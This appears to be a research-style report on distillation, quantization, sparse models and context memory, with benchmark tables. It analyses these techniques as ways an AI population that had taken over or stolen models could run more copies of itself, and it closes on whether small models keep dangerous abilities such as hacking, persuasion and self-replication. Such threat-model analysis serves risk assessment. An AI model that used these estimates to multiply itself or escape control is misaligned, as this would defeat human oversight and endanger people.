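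"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" reports a test on handwritten digits in which a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one, trained normally, made 146. When the smaller network was trained to match the large one at a temperature of 20, it made 74. In another run, every 3 was removed from the smaller network's training examples. After one setting for how readily it guessed 3 was adjusted, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, because the soft targets for the other digits had carried information about what a 3 looks like.

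### Learning from the teacher's written answers

A developer needs access to the teacher's probabilities to train a student this way. Someone who can only send prompts to the teacher can still collect its answers and train the student on them, treating each token as correct. *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025), by Thinking Machines Lab, a company that sells a service for training models, explains that this leads to the same result given enough text. In the example, a single answer would probably leave out "Sydney", but the teacher would write it about once in 150 attempts, so the student would eventually learn that it is a possible answer.

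Early attempts to copy ChatGPT used this method. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations. Human raters judged about 70% of the best students' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But the students did no better than before on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, and sometimes did worse. They had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style without its accuracy. A student trained instead on 6,000 questions and answers like those in one factual test came close to ChatGPT's accuracy on that test.

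Reasoning models changed this, because their written answers can include the steps that led to them. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, on the outputs of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Trained only on questions and final answers, it scored 3% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Training on the frontier models' reasoning raised this to between 52% and 55%. On MATH, a harder set of competition problems, the reasoning raised the score only from 11% to between 12% and 16%. So written reasoning can pass on a method that the student has the capacity to use, but it doesn't make a 3-billion-parameter model good at hard problems.

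Another weakness of training on a teacher's text is that the student only sees situations the teacher got into, and the teacher rarely makes the student's mistakes. When the student makes one, it has to continue from text unlike anything in its training, which makes further mistakes more likely. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, cite a result from robotics and control that if a learner makes errors at a rate ε on the expert's examples, its total error over *n* steps can grow in proportion to ε*n*² in the worst case. A task ten times longer can then produce a hundred times as much error.

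### Letting the student write and the teacher grade

On-policy distillation deals with this by having the student write the text. It has four steps, which the developer repeats:

1. The student writes an answer to a prompt.
2. The teacher reads the answer and computes the probability it would have given each token.
3. The developer compares the two models' probabilities for each token.
4. Training makes the student more likely to write tokens that the teacher rated higher, and less likely to write the others.

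The measure in step 3 is the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average over the student's own tokens of

ln(student's probability) − ln(teacher's probability)

Suppose a poorly trained student assigns "Sydney" a 50% probability and writes it. The teacher assigned it 0.67%, so the difference in their natural log probabilities is about 4.3, a large penalty. When both models assign the same probability, the difference is zero.

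In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, a student model treats a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as ordinary arithmetic. The right answer is zero, because the ice melts. The teacher gave the heaviest penalties to the words that began each wrong line of thought. It gave the final answer almost no penalty, because that answer followed from the earlier mistakes. Reinforcement learning, which trains by trial and error, would only have marked the whole answer wrong.

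Grading every token lets a model learn with much less computing. Thinking Machines Lab first trained Qwen3-8B-Base, an 8-billion-parameter open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on reasoning that a larger model had written for 400,000 prompts. This brought its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest for American high-school students, to 60%. On-policy distillation then raised the score to 70% with about 77,000 more prompts. Thinking Machines estimated that reaching 70% with more written answers would have taken 2 million prompts, and 9 times as much computing if those answers already existed or 30 times if they didn't. Alibaba's Qwen team had earlier reached 74.4% with 1,800 GPU-hours of on-policy distillation, compared with 67.6% for 17,920 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning.

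These are vendors' figures, although Thinking Machines Lab published its recipe. For the teacher in its main experiment, the company used a fully trained model of the same size as the student, because it did slightly better than the 32-billion-parameter teacher. The experiment shows that a model can acquire another's skills with little computing, but not how much of a large model's ability fits into a small one. In another experiment, the company trained a model by reinforcement learning and then distilled the result back into the original version, using between a hundredth and a fiftieth of the computing that the reinforcement learning took. If this holds more widely, an AI population could have one copy learn a skill by trial and error and then train the rest with little computing.

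On-policy distillation works poorly when the student lacks the necessary knowledge. Song and Zheng explain that when the teacher penalises a token the student wrote, the student doesn't learn which token to write instead. If the student is very unlikely to produce the right token, it almost never gets to learn it. Developers therefore usually train the student on written answers first, to introduce new words and facts, and then use on-policy distillation. Thinking Machines Lab considers the knowledge a model gains in pre-training "very difficult to distill".

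### How much ability survives

DeepSeek ran the best-known comparison across student sizes in January 2025. It used its reasoning model R1 to write 800,000 examples and trained six smaller open-weight models on them (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). The table shows R1 and four of the students, which are all based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions with four choices each, and the last column gives each model's rating on Codeforces, a programming contest site.

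| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 2029 |
| 32B student | 32 billion | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 1691 |
| 14B student | 14 billion | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 1481 |
| 7B student | 7 billion | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 1189 |
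| 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 954 |

The small students' results depend heavily on the test. On MATH the 7B student nearly matches R1, but MATH had become easy for reasoning models. On GPQA the smallest student isn't far above the 25% that guessing would give.

The 32B student needs about a twentieth of R1's memory, but it does nearly as much arithmetic for each token, because R1 uses only 37 billion of its parameters at a time. In a data centre, where many copies share one set of weights, replacing R1 with this student might not allow many more copies. The 7B student does about a fifth as much arithmetic as R1 and scores 24 points lower on AIME. When it answered each question 64 times and took the most common answer, it scored 83.3%, higher than a single attempt by R1. But if its answers were about as long as R1's, those 64 attempts would take about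 12 times as much arithmetic as R1's single attempt.

DeepSeek gave the students no reinforcement learning after distillation, so these scores understate what models of their size could do. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce the work, lists versions of the 7B and 1.5B students that reached 69.8% and 43.1% on AIME after reinforcement learning. The teacher still made a large difference. A 32B model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning without R1's examples scored 47.0%, about 26 points below the distilled model of the same size.

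Apple researchers studied how student size, training data and teacher quality interact. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained students and teachers with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters. They found that a student's loss, *L*ₛ, follows

*L*ₛ = *L*ₜ + *G* × (*A* / *N*ₛ^α + *B* / *D*ₛ^β)^γ

*G* = *L*ₜ^(−*c*) × (1 + (*L*ₜ / (*d* × *U*))^(1/*f*))^(−*gf*)

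Here *L*ₜ is the teacher's loss, *N*ₛ is the student's number of parameters, and *D*ₛ is the number of tokens it is distilled on. *U* is the loss that a model of the student's size would reach if it trained on the same amount of ordinary text, and the remaining letters are constants fitted to the data. The term in brackets shrinks as the student gets larger or trains on more data, so a large enough student performs as well as its teacher.

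The factor *G* measures how hard the teacher is to imitate. As the teacher improves, its loss *L*ₜ falls but *G* rises, and beyond some point the student gets worse. Busbridge and colleagues call this the capacity gap. A frontier model may therefore be a poor direct teacher for a very small student, and a mid-sized teacher might work better.

The researchers also found that ordinary training always catches up with distillation if the student gets enough data or compute. Distillation works better when a teacher already exists and the training compute is below a threshold that rises with the student's size. An AI that wanted smaller copies of itself would already have a teacher, so distillation would often be the better choice. But it would mainly reduce the compute needed to reach the best performance a small model can achieve, and probably wouldn't raise that limit much. The study measured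 how well models predict ordinary web text, and its largest models were far smaller than today's frontier models, so the limit could be different for reasoning.

Size also appears to set a limit, at least for very small models. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026), researchers tried to train a single model to match a teacher program that called a model between 3 and 85 times per problem, in a branching tree. A student with 1.7 billion parameters did worse than the teacher however they varied its training, even when training could change all of its weights. A student with 4 billion parameters did better than the teacher.

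Better distillation methods seem to help only a little. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) reports that training with reverse KL raised a 0.6-billion-parameter student's score by 4.3 points on olympiad problems and 3.7 points on a programming test. A 4-billion-parameter student gained 1.8 points on the programming test but nothing on the olympiad problems, although it was still failing about half of them.

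Small students do best on narrow jobs. *MetroLLM-Bench* (2026) tests models that run information kiosks for public transport. After training on this task, a 4-billion-parameter student tied with GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting on the main set of questions and trailed it by about one point overall. Training helped larger models less and made a 27-billion-parameter model slightly worse. Together AI, which sells model training, reports in *Distilling Kimi-K3.1-Pro into Qwen3.8-27B* that its student reached 93% of the teacher's score at translating into Lao. Before the training, the student had answered in Thai. The company chose the task, so the result is more a reason to investigate further than evidence about distillation in general.

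### Facts

The clearest loss is factual knowledge. A model can use the same method on thousands of problems, but it has to store each unrelated fact separately. Bojie Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, asked models 1,400 factual questions, from common knowledge to details about obscure researchers. Across 93 open-weight models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score. At that rate, a model a hundred times smaller would score about 32 points lower.

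Newer models did not do measurably better on Li's questions than older ones of the same size. Researchers have estimated that the model size needed for a given score on general tests halves about every three and a half months. If that had held for Li's questions, scores at a fixed size would have risen by about 1.3 points a month. Li measured a rise of 0.13 points a month, which could not be distinguished from zero. For mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted the score better than the number active for each token, which suggests that facts are spread across all of the weights.

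Smaller models lose uncommon facts first. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked models to list academic papers on 24 topics, some with millions of publications and some with fewer than 50. The quality of the references rose with both the size of the model and the amount written about the topic:

quality = σ(α log₁₀ *P* + β log₁₀ *S* + γ)

where *P* is the number of parameters, *S* is the number of papers on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Across 16 models the formula explained 60% of the variation. The 8-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen3 series scored 0.054 out of 1, so it invented most of what it listed.

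A copy with access to documents could look up many of the facts it lacks. Apple researchers have also tried building the storage into the model. In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025), a small model fetches a block of extra parameters that suits the text it is reading and leaves the rest in cheaper storage. Either approach would make the lost facts matter less, but looking things up gives a copy more text to hold in its context memory, which already limits how many copies can run on long tasks. A copy also has to recognise that it's missing a fact before it will look for it.

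### Breadth and long tasks

Student models often do better on tests that resemble their training examples than on other work. With reasoning traces, students can learn a much wider range of things than Gudibande and colleagues found in 2023, but the best results are still in mathematics, programming and science questions, where developers can easily generate problems and check answers. A model with a narrow job, such as running a kiosk, can be small without losing any breadth it needs. An AI population would need many different skills, though it could train a separate small model for each.

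Distillation may reduce performance on tasks with many steps more than it reduces exam scores. Suppose a teacher gets each step right 99.5% of the time and a student 98%. The difference is hard to notice on a single question, but on a 100-step task where any error is fatal, the teacher succeeds about 61% of the time and the student about 13%. Real agents can notice and correct some of their errors, and on-policy distillation gives a student practice at this. But Song and Zheng point out that an agent's actions also change what its tools return, so the teacher may have to judge situations it would never have got into itself, and the effects of a bad decision may not appear until much later. DeepSeek's tests of its students, including the programming tests, don't involve long work with tools.

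### Epoch AI's estimate of the overall gain

In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI asked whether distillation could let companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute match their models. It concluded that distillation could cut the compute needed for broad abilities by several times, but probably not by ten. The savings seemed to vary widely by benchmark. To match the smaller models distilled from R1 without using distillation, a developer would have needed several times more pre-training compute on GPQA and roughly hundreds of times more on MATH.

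Epoch AI therefore looked for evidence covering a wider range of abilities. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth as many training tokens. Other parts of its training may have helped, so Epoch AI treats this sixfold reduction as an upper bound on distillation's contribution. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they came from, judging by how fast they run. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, but the mini models do much worse on some benchmarks, especially those that need a lot of knowledge.

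The evidence mixes savings in training data with savings in size, and Epoch AI acknowledges that neither converts neatly into savings in compute. Its estimate concerns the compute needed to develop a model, whereas the number of copies depends on the compute needed to run one. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad set of abilities. It also doubts that distillation alone can produce good agents, because they usually need large-scale reinforcement learning of their own.

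Epoch AI wrote that R1's students needed only about 4 billion tokens of examples, so the amount of data is unlikely to stop anyone from distilling a model. Epoch also wrote in its footnotes that the students learned from R1's full probabilities, but DeepSeek says it trained them in the ordinary way on written answers. Training on written answers makes the result more relevant to an AI or a company that can only read a teacher's text.

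### A measurement that would settle it

An experiment could measure how much general ability fits into a model of a given size. A laboratory would use one strong teacher to train students at a tenth, a hundredth and a thousandth of its size. Kimi K3 would be a suitable teacher because its weights are public, and its students would have about 280 billion, 28 billion and 2.8 billion parameters. Each student would get the best available distillation, followed by reinforcement learning. The laboratory would also train models of the same sizes without a teacher, to measure how much distillation adds.

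The tests would need to include tasks that nobody used when designing the training. The tasks should take from minutes to days, like METR's, and the students should attempt them with and without access to documents. Training each student several times would also matter, because in *MetroLLM-Bench* the scores of 2-billion-parameter students varied by about 4 points either way between training runs, compared with 0.1 points for 27-billion-parameter students.

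The most useful result would be the number of tasks each model completes per chip-hour. If a student uses a tenth as many chip-hours per attempt as its teacher, it completes at least as many tasks per chip-hour when it succeeds at least a tenth as often, as long as checking the attempts takes little compute. The experiment would show how this rate changes with model size and task length, and at what size students stop completing the longest tasks.

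## How quantization and sparse models save compute, and where the savings stop

Besides distilling a new, smaller model, an AI could run more copies of a model it already has by quantizing it, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. It could also choose a sparse model, which leaves most of its weights idle for any one token. Rounding a large model's weights from 16 bits to 4 seems to reduce its ability only a little, but rounding them to 2 bits reduces it a lot. Developers of the largest open-weight models already use about 4 bits, so the copy counts include much of this saving. Neither method does much to reduce context memory, which can fill half a server or more when agents work on long texts.

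### Rounding the weights

Developers usually store each weight in 16 bits, or two bytes, during training. At that precision, the 1.6 trillion weights of DeepSeek V4 Pro would fill 3.2 terabytes, and at 4 bits they fill 0.8 terabytes. The same reduction shrinks a model with 27 billion weights from 54 gigabytes to 13.5.

Four bits can represent only 16 different values. Software therefore divides the weights into small groups, typically of 128, and keeps a more precise scaling factor for each group, as Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) explain in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*. If the largest weight in a group is 0.7, a scaling factor of 0.1 lets the whole numbers from −8 to 7 stand for −0.8 to 0.7. A weight of 0.32 is then stored as 3, which the chip reads as 0.3. If the group also contains an outlier of 7, the scaling factor has to rise to 1, and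 every weight between −0.5 and 0.5, including the 0.32, becomes zero.

Early methods tried to keep each rounded weight as close as possible to the original. Newer ones run some sample text through the model and try to keep the output of each layer close, because an error in a weight does little harm if the weight only multiplies small inputs. They minimise ‖*XW*ᵀ − *XŴ*ᵀ‖ instead of ‖*W* − *Ŵ*‖, where *X* is the input, *W* the original weights and *Ŵ* the rounded ones. GPTQ, one of the most popular methods, rounds a few weights at a time and adjusts the remaining ones to cancel the error. AWQ finds the weights that multiply the largest inputs and rescales them before rounding so that they lose less precision. Both need very little sample text. *Beyond Accuracy* (Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues, 2026), which tested both methods, used 256 samples of at most 1,024 tokens.

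GPTQ and AWQ quantize a finished model. A developer can also train a model to tolerate low precision, as DeepSeek did in the later stages of training V4. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the training software keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights and rounds them to 4 bits before each calculation. It then updates the 32-bit copy as though no rounding had happened, so the model gradually learns weights that still work after rounding. This saves compute when the model runs, but not during training, because the chips still multiply at higher precision then.

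### Sparse models

Each layer of a mixture-of-experts model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 61 layers. In each one, the router picks 6 of 384 experts, and every token also goes through one shared expert. Each expert has about 66 million weights, so together the experts hold about 1.55 trillion, or 97% of the model's weights. A token uses about 28 billion of these, and other parts of the model that process every token bring the total to 49 billion.

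That works out at roughly 98 billion operations per token, but the chips still have to hold all the weights. Several hundred copies in a batch will together need almost every expert, so the chips also have to read nearly all the weights. Kimi K3 is too large to fit on a single server of NVIDIA's B200 chips, according to *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), SemiAnalysis's main report on its agent benchmark.

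A small model that uses all its weights for every token, such as R1's 32B student, saves much more memory than arithmetic. One with 27 billion weights needs about 2% of V4 Pro's memory but 55% of its arithmetic. DeepSeek's smaller sparse model, V4 Flash, uses only 13 billion of its 284 billion weights for each token, so it does half as much arithmetic as the 27-billion-weight model but needs ten times the memory. An AI that had taken over a data centre could probably run more copies of a sparse model, while one spread across ordinary computers might not have enough memory for it.

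Sparse models with few active weights can do well at practical work. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on a Korean model, reports scores for MiniMax-M2.7, which has 10 billion active weights, and Kimi K2.6, which has 32 billion. On GDPval, a test of office work, MiniMax-M2.7 is rated 1158 and Kimi 1190, which means judges would prefer Kimi's work about 55% of the time. The gap is larger on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, where MiniMax-M2.7 scored 28.1% and Kimi 35.9%. DeepSeek found that its smaller model, V4 Flash, matched V4 Pro on several agent tests but did worse on the hardest ones and knew fewer facts. Flash came close to Pro at reasoning when it could think for longer, which uses up some of the compute it saves.

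### Measured losses

Quantizing a model to 8 bits usually reduces its accuracy too little to matter. *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?* (2024) found that models kept their accuracy in an 8-bit floating-point format, in which each number has its own exponent. They lost 1 to 3% per task with 8-bit whole numbers, and about the same when only the weights were stored in 4 bits. Going from 8 bits to 4 shrank the 688-billion-parameter A.X K2 from 646 gigabytes to 370 and lowered its average score from 78.95 to 78.19. The file didn't quite halve, probably because some parts stayed at higher precision.

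Below 4 bits, the damage depends heavily on the model and the method. The table gives average scores for two models. *Efficient Quantization of Mixture-of-Experts with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) tested Mixtral 8x7B, an older sparse model, on eight benchmarks, and *Right On Q* (2026) tested Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, on nine.

| Model and method | 16 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
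| Mixtral 8x7B, same precision for every expert | 72.7 | 70.9 | 58.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, precision varied by expert | 72.7 | not given | 62.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, GPTQ | 67.6 | 16.1 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, AutoRound | 67.6 | 52.0 | 11.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, trained further on its own reasoning | 67.6 | 60.8 | not given |

Most of the Mixtral tests are multiple-choice, so a badly damaged model still gets some answers right by guessing. The Qwen3 tests include programming and competition mathematics, where one wrong step can make the whole answer wrong. Further training recovered most of what the small model lost at 3 bits, but an AI would need chips and time for that training.

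Developers can store different experts in a sparse model at different levels of precision. *ProQuant* (2026) found that storing experts at 1 bit caused errors that later, more precise layers couldn't correct. At an average of about 2 bits per weight, deleting some experts and using the saved bits for the important ones worked better.

In 2026 a compression of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B reduced it from 245 gigabytes to 48 GiB, or about 3.4 bits per original weight. A common objection to such results is that the benchmarks are too easy, so a damaged version can score almost as well as an original that gets nearly everything right. In *Right On Q*, for example, the best 3-bit version of Qwen3-1.7B kept 97% of the original's score on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, but only 78% on the AIME mathematics contest. The version made with AutoRound kept 93% on GSM8K and 35% on AIME.

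Agent benchmarks can also hide damage from quantization. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested open-weight models as customer-service agents at 16, 8 and 4 bits. None of the ten combinations of model and task showed a reliable change in final score. But when Google's Gemma-4-31B handled telecom customers, the share of its tool calls that named a tool it didn't have rose from 19.5% at 16 bits to 38.3% at 4 bits. Its score hardly changed because the benchmark allows ten failed calls per conversation. When the researchers counted only conversations with at most two failed calls, the 4-bit version scored 16.7 points lower than the 16-bit version.

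This was the worst case. The model's 8-bit version was fine, and Alibaba's Qwen-3.6 models showed no significant damage even at 4 bits. Jang and colleagues think quantization mostly makes a model repeat mistakes it already made. In the telecom test, only 0.18% of the 4-bit model's invented tool names were ones it had never used at 16 bits. A prompt telling the model to diagnose each failed call and try again removed the damage. The 4-bit model also made 9.4 tool calls per conversation instead of 7.3, which used up some of the compute it saved.

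Mehboob and colleagues tested four coding models on contest problems and found no statistically significant loss at 4 bits, with files about 3.4 times smaller. But the models solved only 5 to 14% of the problems, so a large relative loss could easily go unnoticed. All six quantized Qwen versions did worse than the originals. The largest Qwen model fell from 13.9% to 10.7% with AWQ quantization, losing almost a quarter of its solutions. The fourth model, Devstral, did slightly better after quantization. These results are compatible with no loss or with a loss large enough to cancel a good part of the saving.

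### Whether heavily trained models lose more

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained 465 language models, most of them with 30 to 220 million weights, and quantized each one to several precisions. They found that the increase in loss after quantization roughly follows

δ = *C* × (*D*^*a* / *N*^*b*) × e^(−*P*/*c*)

where *D* is the number of training tokens, *N* is the number of weights, *P* is the number of bits per weight after rounding, and the other letters are fitted constants. Each bit removed therefore multiplies the damage by the same factor. Since *a* and *b* are similar, the damage also grows with the number of training tokens per weight. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model packs more information into each weight as it trains, so rounding destroys more of it. Past some point, more training makes the quantized model worse.

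If this holds for larger models, small models are a poor choice for heavy quantization, because developers often train them for a very long time. The extra training makes a model better without increasing the compute needed to run it. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 2,000 tokens per weight, a hundred times the Chinchilla rule of thumb. An AI that used both a smaller model and fewer bits per weight would then save less compute than the two savings multiplied together. Training at low precision from the start also has limits. One estimate is that a model trained entirely below 4 bits would need more than four times as many weights to reach the same loss.

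Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues think the earlier researchers mistook the cause of the damage. Developers usually lower the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the weights, near the end of training. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues quantized saved versions of open models from different stages of training. In SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, the damage stayed roughly constant for most of 11 trillion tokens, then rose sharply as the learning rate fell. They also trained their own 160-million-parameter models on between 12 and 100 billion tokens, and quantization damaged them all about equally.

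Other studies still find that the amount of training data matters. *Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training* (2025) reports that the loss from 4-bit weights and activations grows with training tokens even when developers train the model for low precision. *Scaling Laws for Floating-Point Quantization Training* (2025) also finds that more training hurts beyond a certain amount of data. Neither result shows whether the data or the learning-rate schedule is the cause. For large models, the study by Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues is the better guide, because it includes models of up to 32 billion parameters trained on trillions of tokens, whereas the largest model in Kumar and colleagues' study had 1.7 billion parameters.

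An AI compressing someone else's model can't change how the developer trained it. If the learning rate used in training causes some models to quantize well and others badly, the AI would have to try several existing models or train one further.

### The saving is partly spent

Published weights suggest that developers of large open models have already moved to about 4 bits per weight. Kimi K3's weights average about 4.5 bits each. DeepSeek serves V4's expert weights at 4 bits, so Epoch AI's estimate of 1.9 billion copies of V4 Pro very probably already includes the saving from quantization, and going from 16 bits to 4 wouldn't multiply it by four. Closed developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI rarely discuss the precision of their models, but they have the same reasons to lower it.

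Even where a model still runs at 8 bits, going to 4 may not raise a server's total output much. On current chips, multiplying by 4-bit weights is no faster than multiplying by 8-bit ones, so the main gain is less time spent moving the weights to the processors. *DeepSeek-V4* estimates that future hardware could make the 4-bit multiplications a third more efficient.

In Epoch AI's simplified model of a rack running Kimi K2.6, with requests of 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, a batch of 869 copies takes 1.3 seconds with 4-bit weights and 2.2 seconds with 8-bit weights. A full batch of 1,738 copies takes 2.6 seconds with either, because arithmetic has become the bottleneck. Real racks use their memory less efficiently, so they need much larger batches before the 4-bit advantage disappears.

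When an agent works on a long task, each request repeats most of the text from the one before, so the server can keep the context memory instead of processing that text again. This saves a lot of arithmetic, but the server needs space to store the context.

### Context memory

Quantizing the weights doesn't shrink the context memory. In the agents that Jang and colleagues tested, the context memory stayed at 16 bits even when the weights were at 4 bits.

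The AgentX benchmark replays 393 coding sessions that SemiAnalysis recorded from its own use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The median request had 88,000 input tokens, and one in a hundred had more than 675,000. Inputs are much shorter in the AA-AgentPerf benchmark, which gave the figure of 57.5 agents per GB300 chip. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* gives a mean of about 27,000 tokens and a maximum of 131,000, partly because the testers cut sessions to fit the models' limits. A chip would probably support fewer agents with sessions like SemiAnalysis's. Both benchmarks consist of programming work, and AI copies doing other jobs might need more or less context.

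SemiAnalysis also compared two chips that differ mainly in memory. NVIDIA's B300 has 50% more high-bandwidth memory than the B200. Running V4 Pro, a group of B300s held about 43 million tokens of context, and the same number of B200s held 22 million. Context capacity nearly doubled because the weights take up the same space on either chip, so all the extra memory can hold context. These figures imply that the weights and other fixed data filled about 48% of the B200s' memory and 32% of the B300s'.

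If the fixed data consists entirely of 4-bit weights, the same figures imply that going from 8 bits to 4 would nearly double the context that the B300s could hold. Going from 4 bits to 2 would add only about 23% on the B300s and 45% on the B200s, and the measured losses become severe at 2 bits.

Switching to a smaller model helps less than its size suggests. V4 Flash has less than a fifth as many weights as V4 Pro, but it needs about 70% as much context memory for a million tokens of text. This is because it stores about the same amount per layer and has 43 layers to V4 Pro's 61. If the 70% ratio also holds for shorter texts, the servers in SemiAnalysis's test could hold only 2 to 2.5 times as many sessions with V4 Flash as with V4 Pro.

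Developers are shrinking context memory directly. In V4, some layers combine the entries for every 4 tokens into one and others combine every 128. At a million tokens, this merging and lower precision together reduce context memory to about 2% of what a common older design would need. Serving software has also wasted a lot of space. Quilici and colleagues report that one program cut V4's stored context per token almost twentyfold by keeping only the useful parts.

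A server can also move context to its ordinary memory, which is slower but much cheaper. In one test described in the AgentX report, reloading 32,000 tokens this way took 0.32 seconds, while processing the text again took about 2.5 seconds. Reloading becomes very slow when a server relies on it for too many users, but an AI population might tolerate delays that paying customers wouldn't. If these methods keep improving, memory will limit the number of copies less and arithmetic will limit it more. Everyone else running agents would benefit too.

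### Counting the extra copies

The best test of how many useful copies quantization adds would be to run one large open model, such as V4 Pro, on the same server at 8, 4, 3 and 2 bits and count the tasks it finishes per hour. The tasks should be long, and hard enough that the 8-bit version fails about half of them, so that any loss of ability at lower precision is visible. The count should include the time lost to failed tool calls and repeated attempts. AgentX can't measure this, because it replays recorded sessions and doesn't check whether the model could have done the work. The agent benchmarks that Jang and colleagues and Mehboob and colleagues used do check the work, but they don't measure how many agents a server can support.

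If 2-bit weights let a server hold 23 to 45% more sessions than 4-bit weights at the same speed, as the memory figures suggest, a 2-bit copy would have to finish at least roughly 69 to 81% as many tasks as a 4-bit copy to be worth using. Closed developers may already run their best models at 4 bits, in which case an AI that stole one would have little to gain from quantizing it further.

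## Whether smaller models keep dangerous abilities

An AI population could give its small copies ordinary work such as writing code, but a takeover would probably also need dangerous capabilities, meaning skills that could cause large-scale harm. Examples are advanced hacking, help with biological weapons, and self-replication, in which an AI copies itself to new machines. Small models keep some of these skills better than others. They can write persuasive messages about as well as many larger models and can copy themselves between poorly protected servers. They are less reliable at finding software flaws without guidance, and probably also at tasks that need a lot of specialist knowledge.

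### Scams and propaganda

In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) calls a model "low-compute" if it has fewer than 30 billion parameters. Puri, who works at the research organisation RAND, took scores for more than 5,000 models from a leaderboard on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and averaged each model's results on six tests of reasoning, mathematics, science and following instructions. Over about a year, the size a model needed to average 35% fell roughly tenfold.

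This is weak evidence about danger. None of the six tests measures a harmful skill, and Puri acknowledges that developers may tune their models to do well on such tests. The best model on the leaderboard averaged only 52%, and the data seem to end around May 2025.

Puri also estimated how much computing a criminal or propagandist would need for several kinds of campaign, including disinformation, phishing, and faked voices and images. Puri based the size of the campaigns on real cases, using the 50,000 to 100,000 automated posts around the Brexit vote for disinformation. Ten V100s, old NVIDIA chips that together cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would have been enough for every campaign, even at the upper estimates.

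These estimates assume that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters are good enough for the job, and Puri accepts that nobody has fully proved this. The best support is an experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in which open models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group and as persuasive as many larger models. The support for phishing is more indirect. Puri cites a study of Claude 3.5 and applies it to small models because several of them have since overtaken Claude 3.5 in a ranking based on users' votes, but users may prefer a model's answers for reasons unrelated to how well it deceives people.

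Campaigns of this size need little compute. A hundred thousand posts of 50 tokens each come to 5 million tokens, which a single copy writing 35 tokens a second would finish in under two days, so an AI could use a frontier copy. Small models would matter more if the AI wanted to hold long, individual conversations with millions of people.

### Open-weight, cheap to run, and small

All the models in this table are open-weight, but they differ greatly in size and in how much compute they need to run. The compute depends mainly on a model's active parameters, and the size on its total parameters. People often treat being open-weight, being small and needing little compute as the same property.

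| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Memory for the weights at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 800 GB |
| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 55 billion | 550 GB |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 122 billion | 10 billion | 61 GB |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 120 billion | 5.1 billion | 60 GB |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 27 billion | 13.5 GB |
| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI) | 20 billion | 3.6 billion | 10 GB |

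Gpt-oss-120b does about a fifth as much arithmetic per token as Qwen3.6-27B but needs more than four times the memory, so Qwen3.6-27B would be easier to run on an ordinary computer.

The best-known figures on how quickly open models catch up with closed ones concern very large models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared models on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached each open model's score. On 3 December 2026 the leading open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Closed developers may have reached these scores even earlier with models they hadn't released.

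Open models are further behind at hacking. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute found that DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, both Chinese models, matched closed models released four to seven months before them. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation put V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier on a broader set of tests in April 2026. Such models are much cheaper to run than closed ones, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, but V4 Pro is still a large model.

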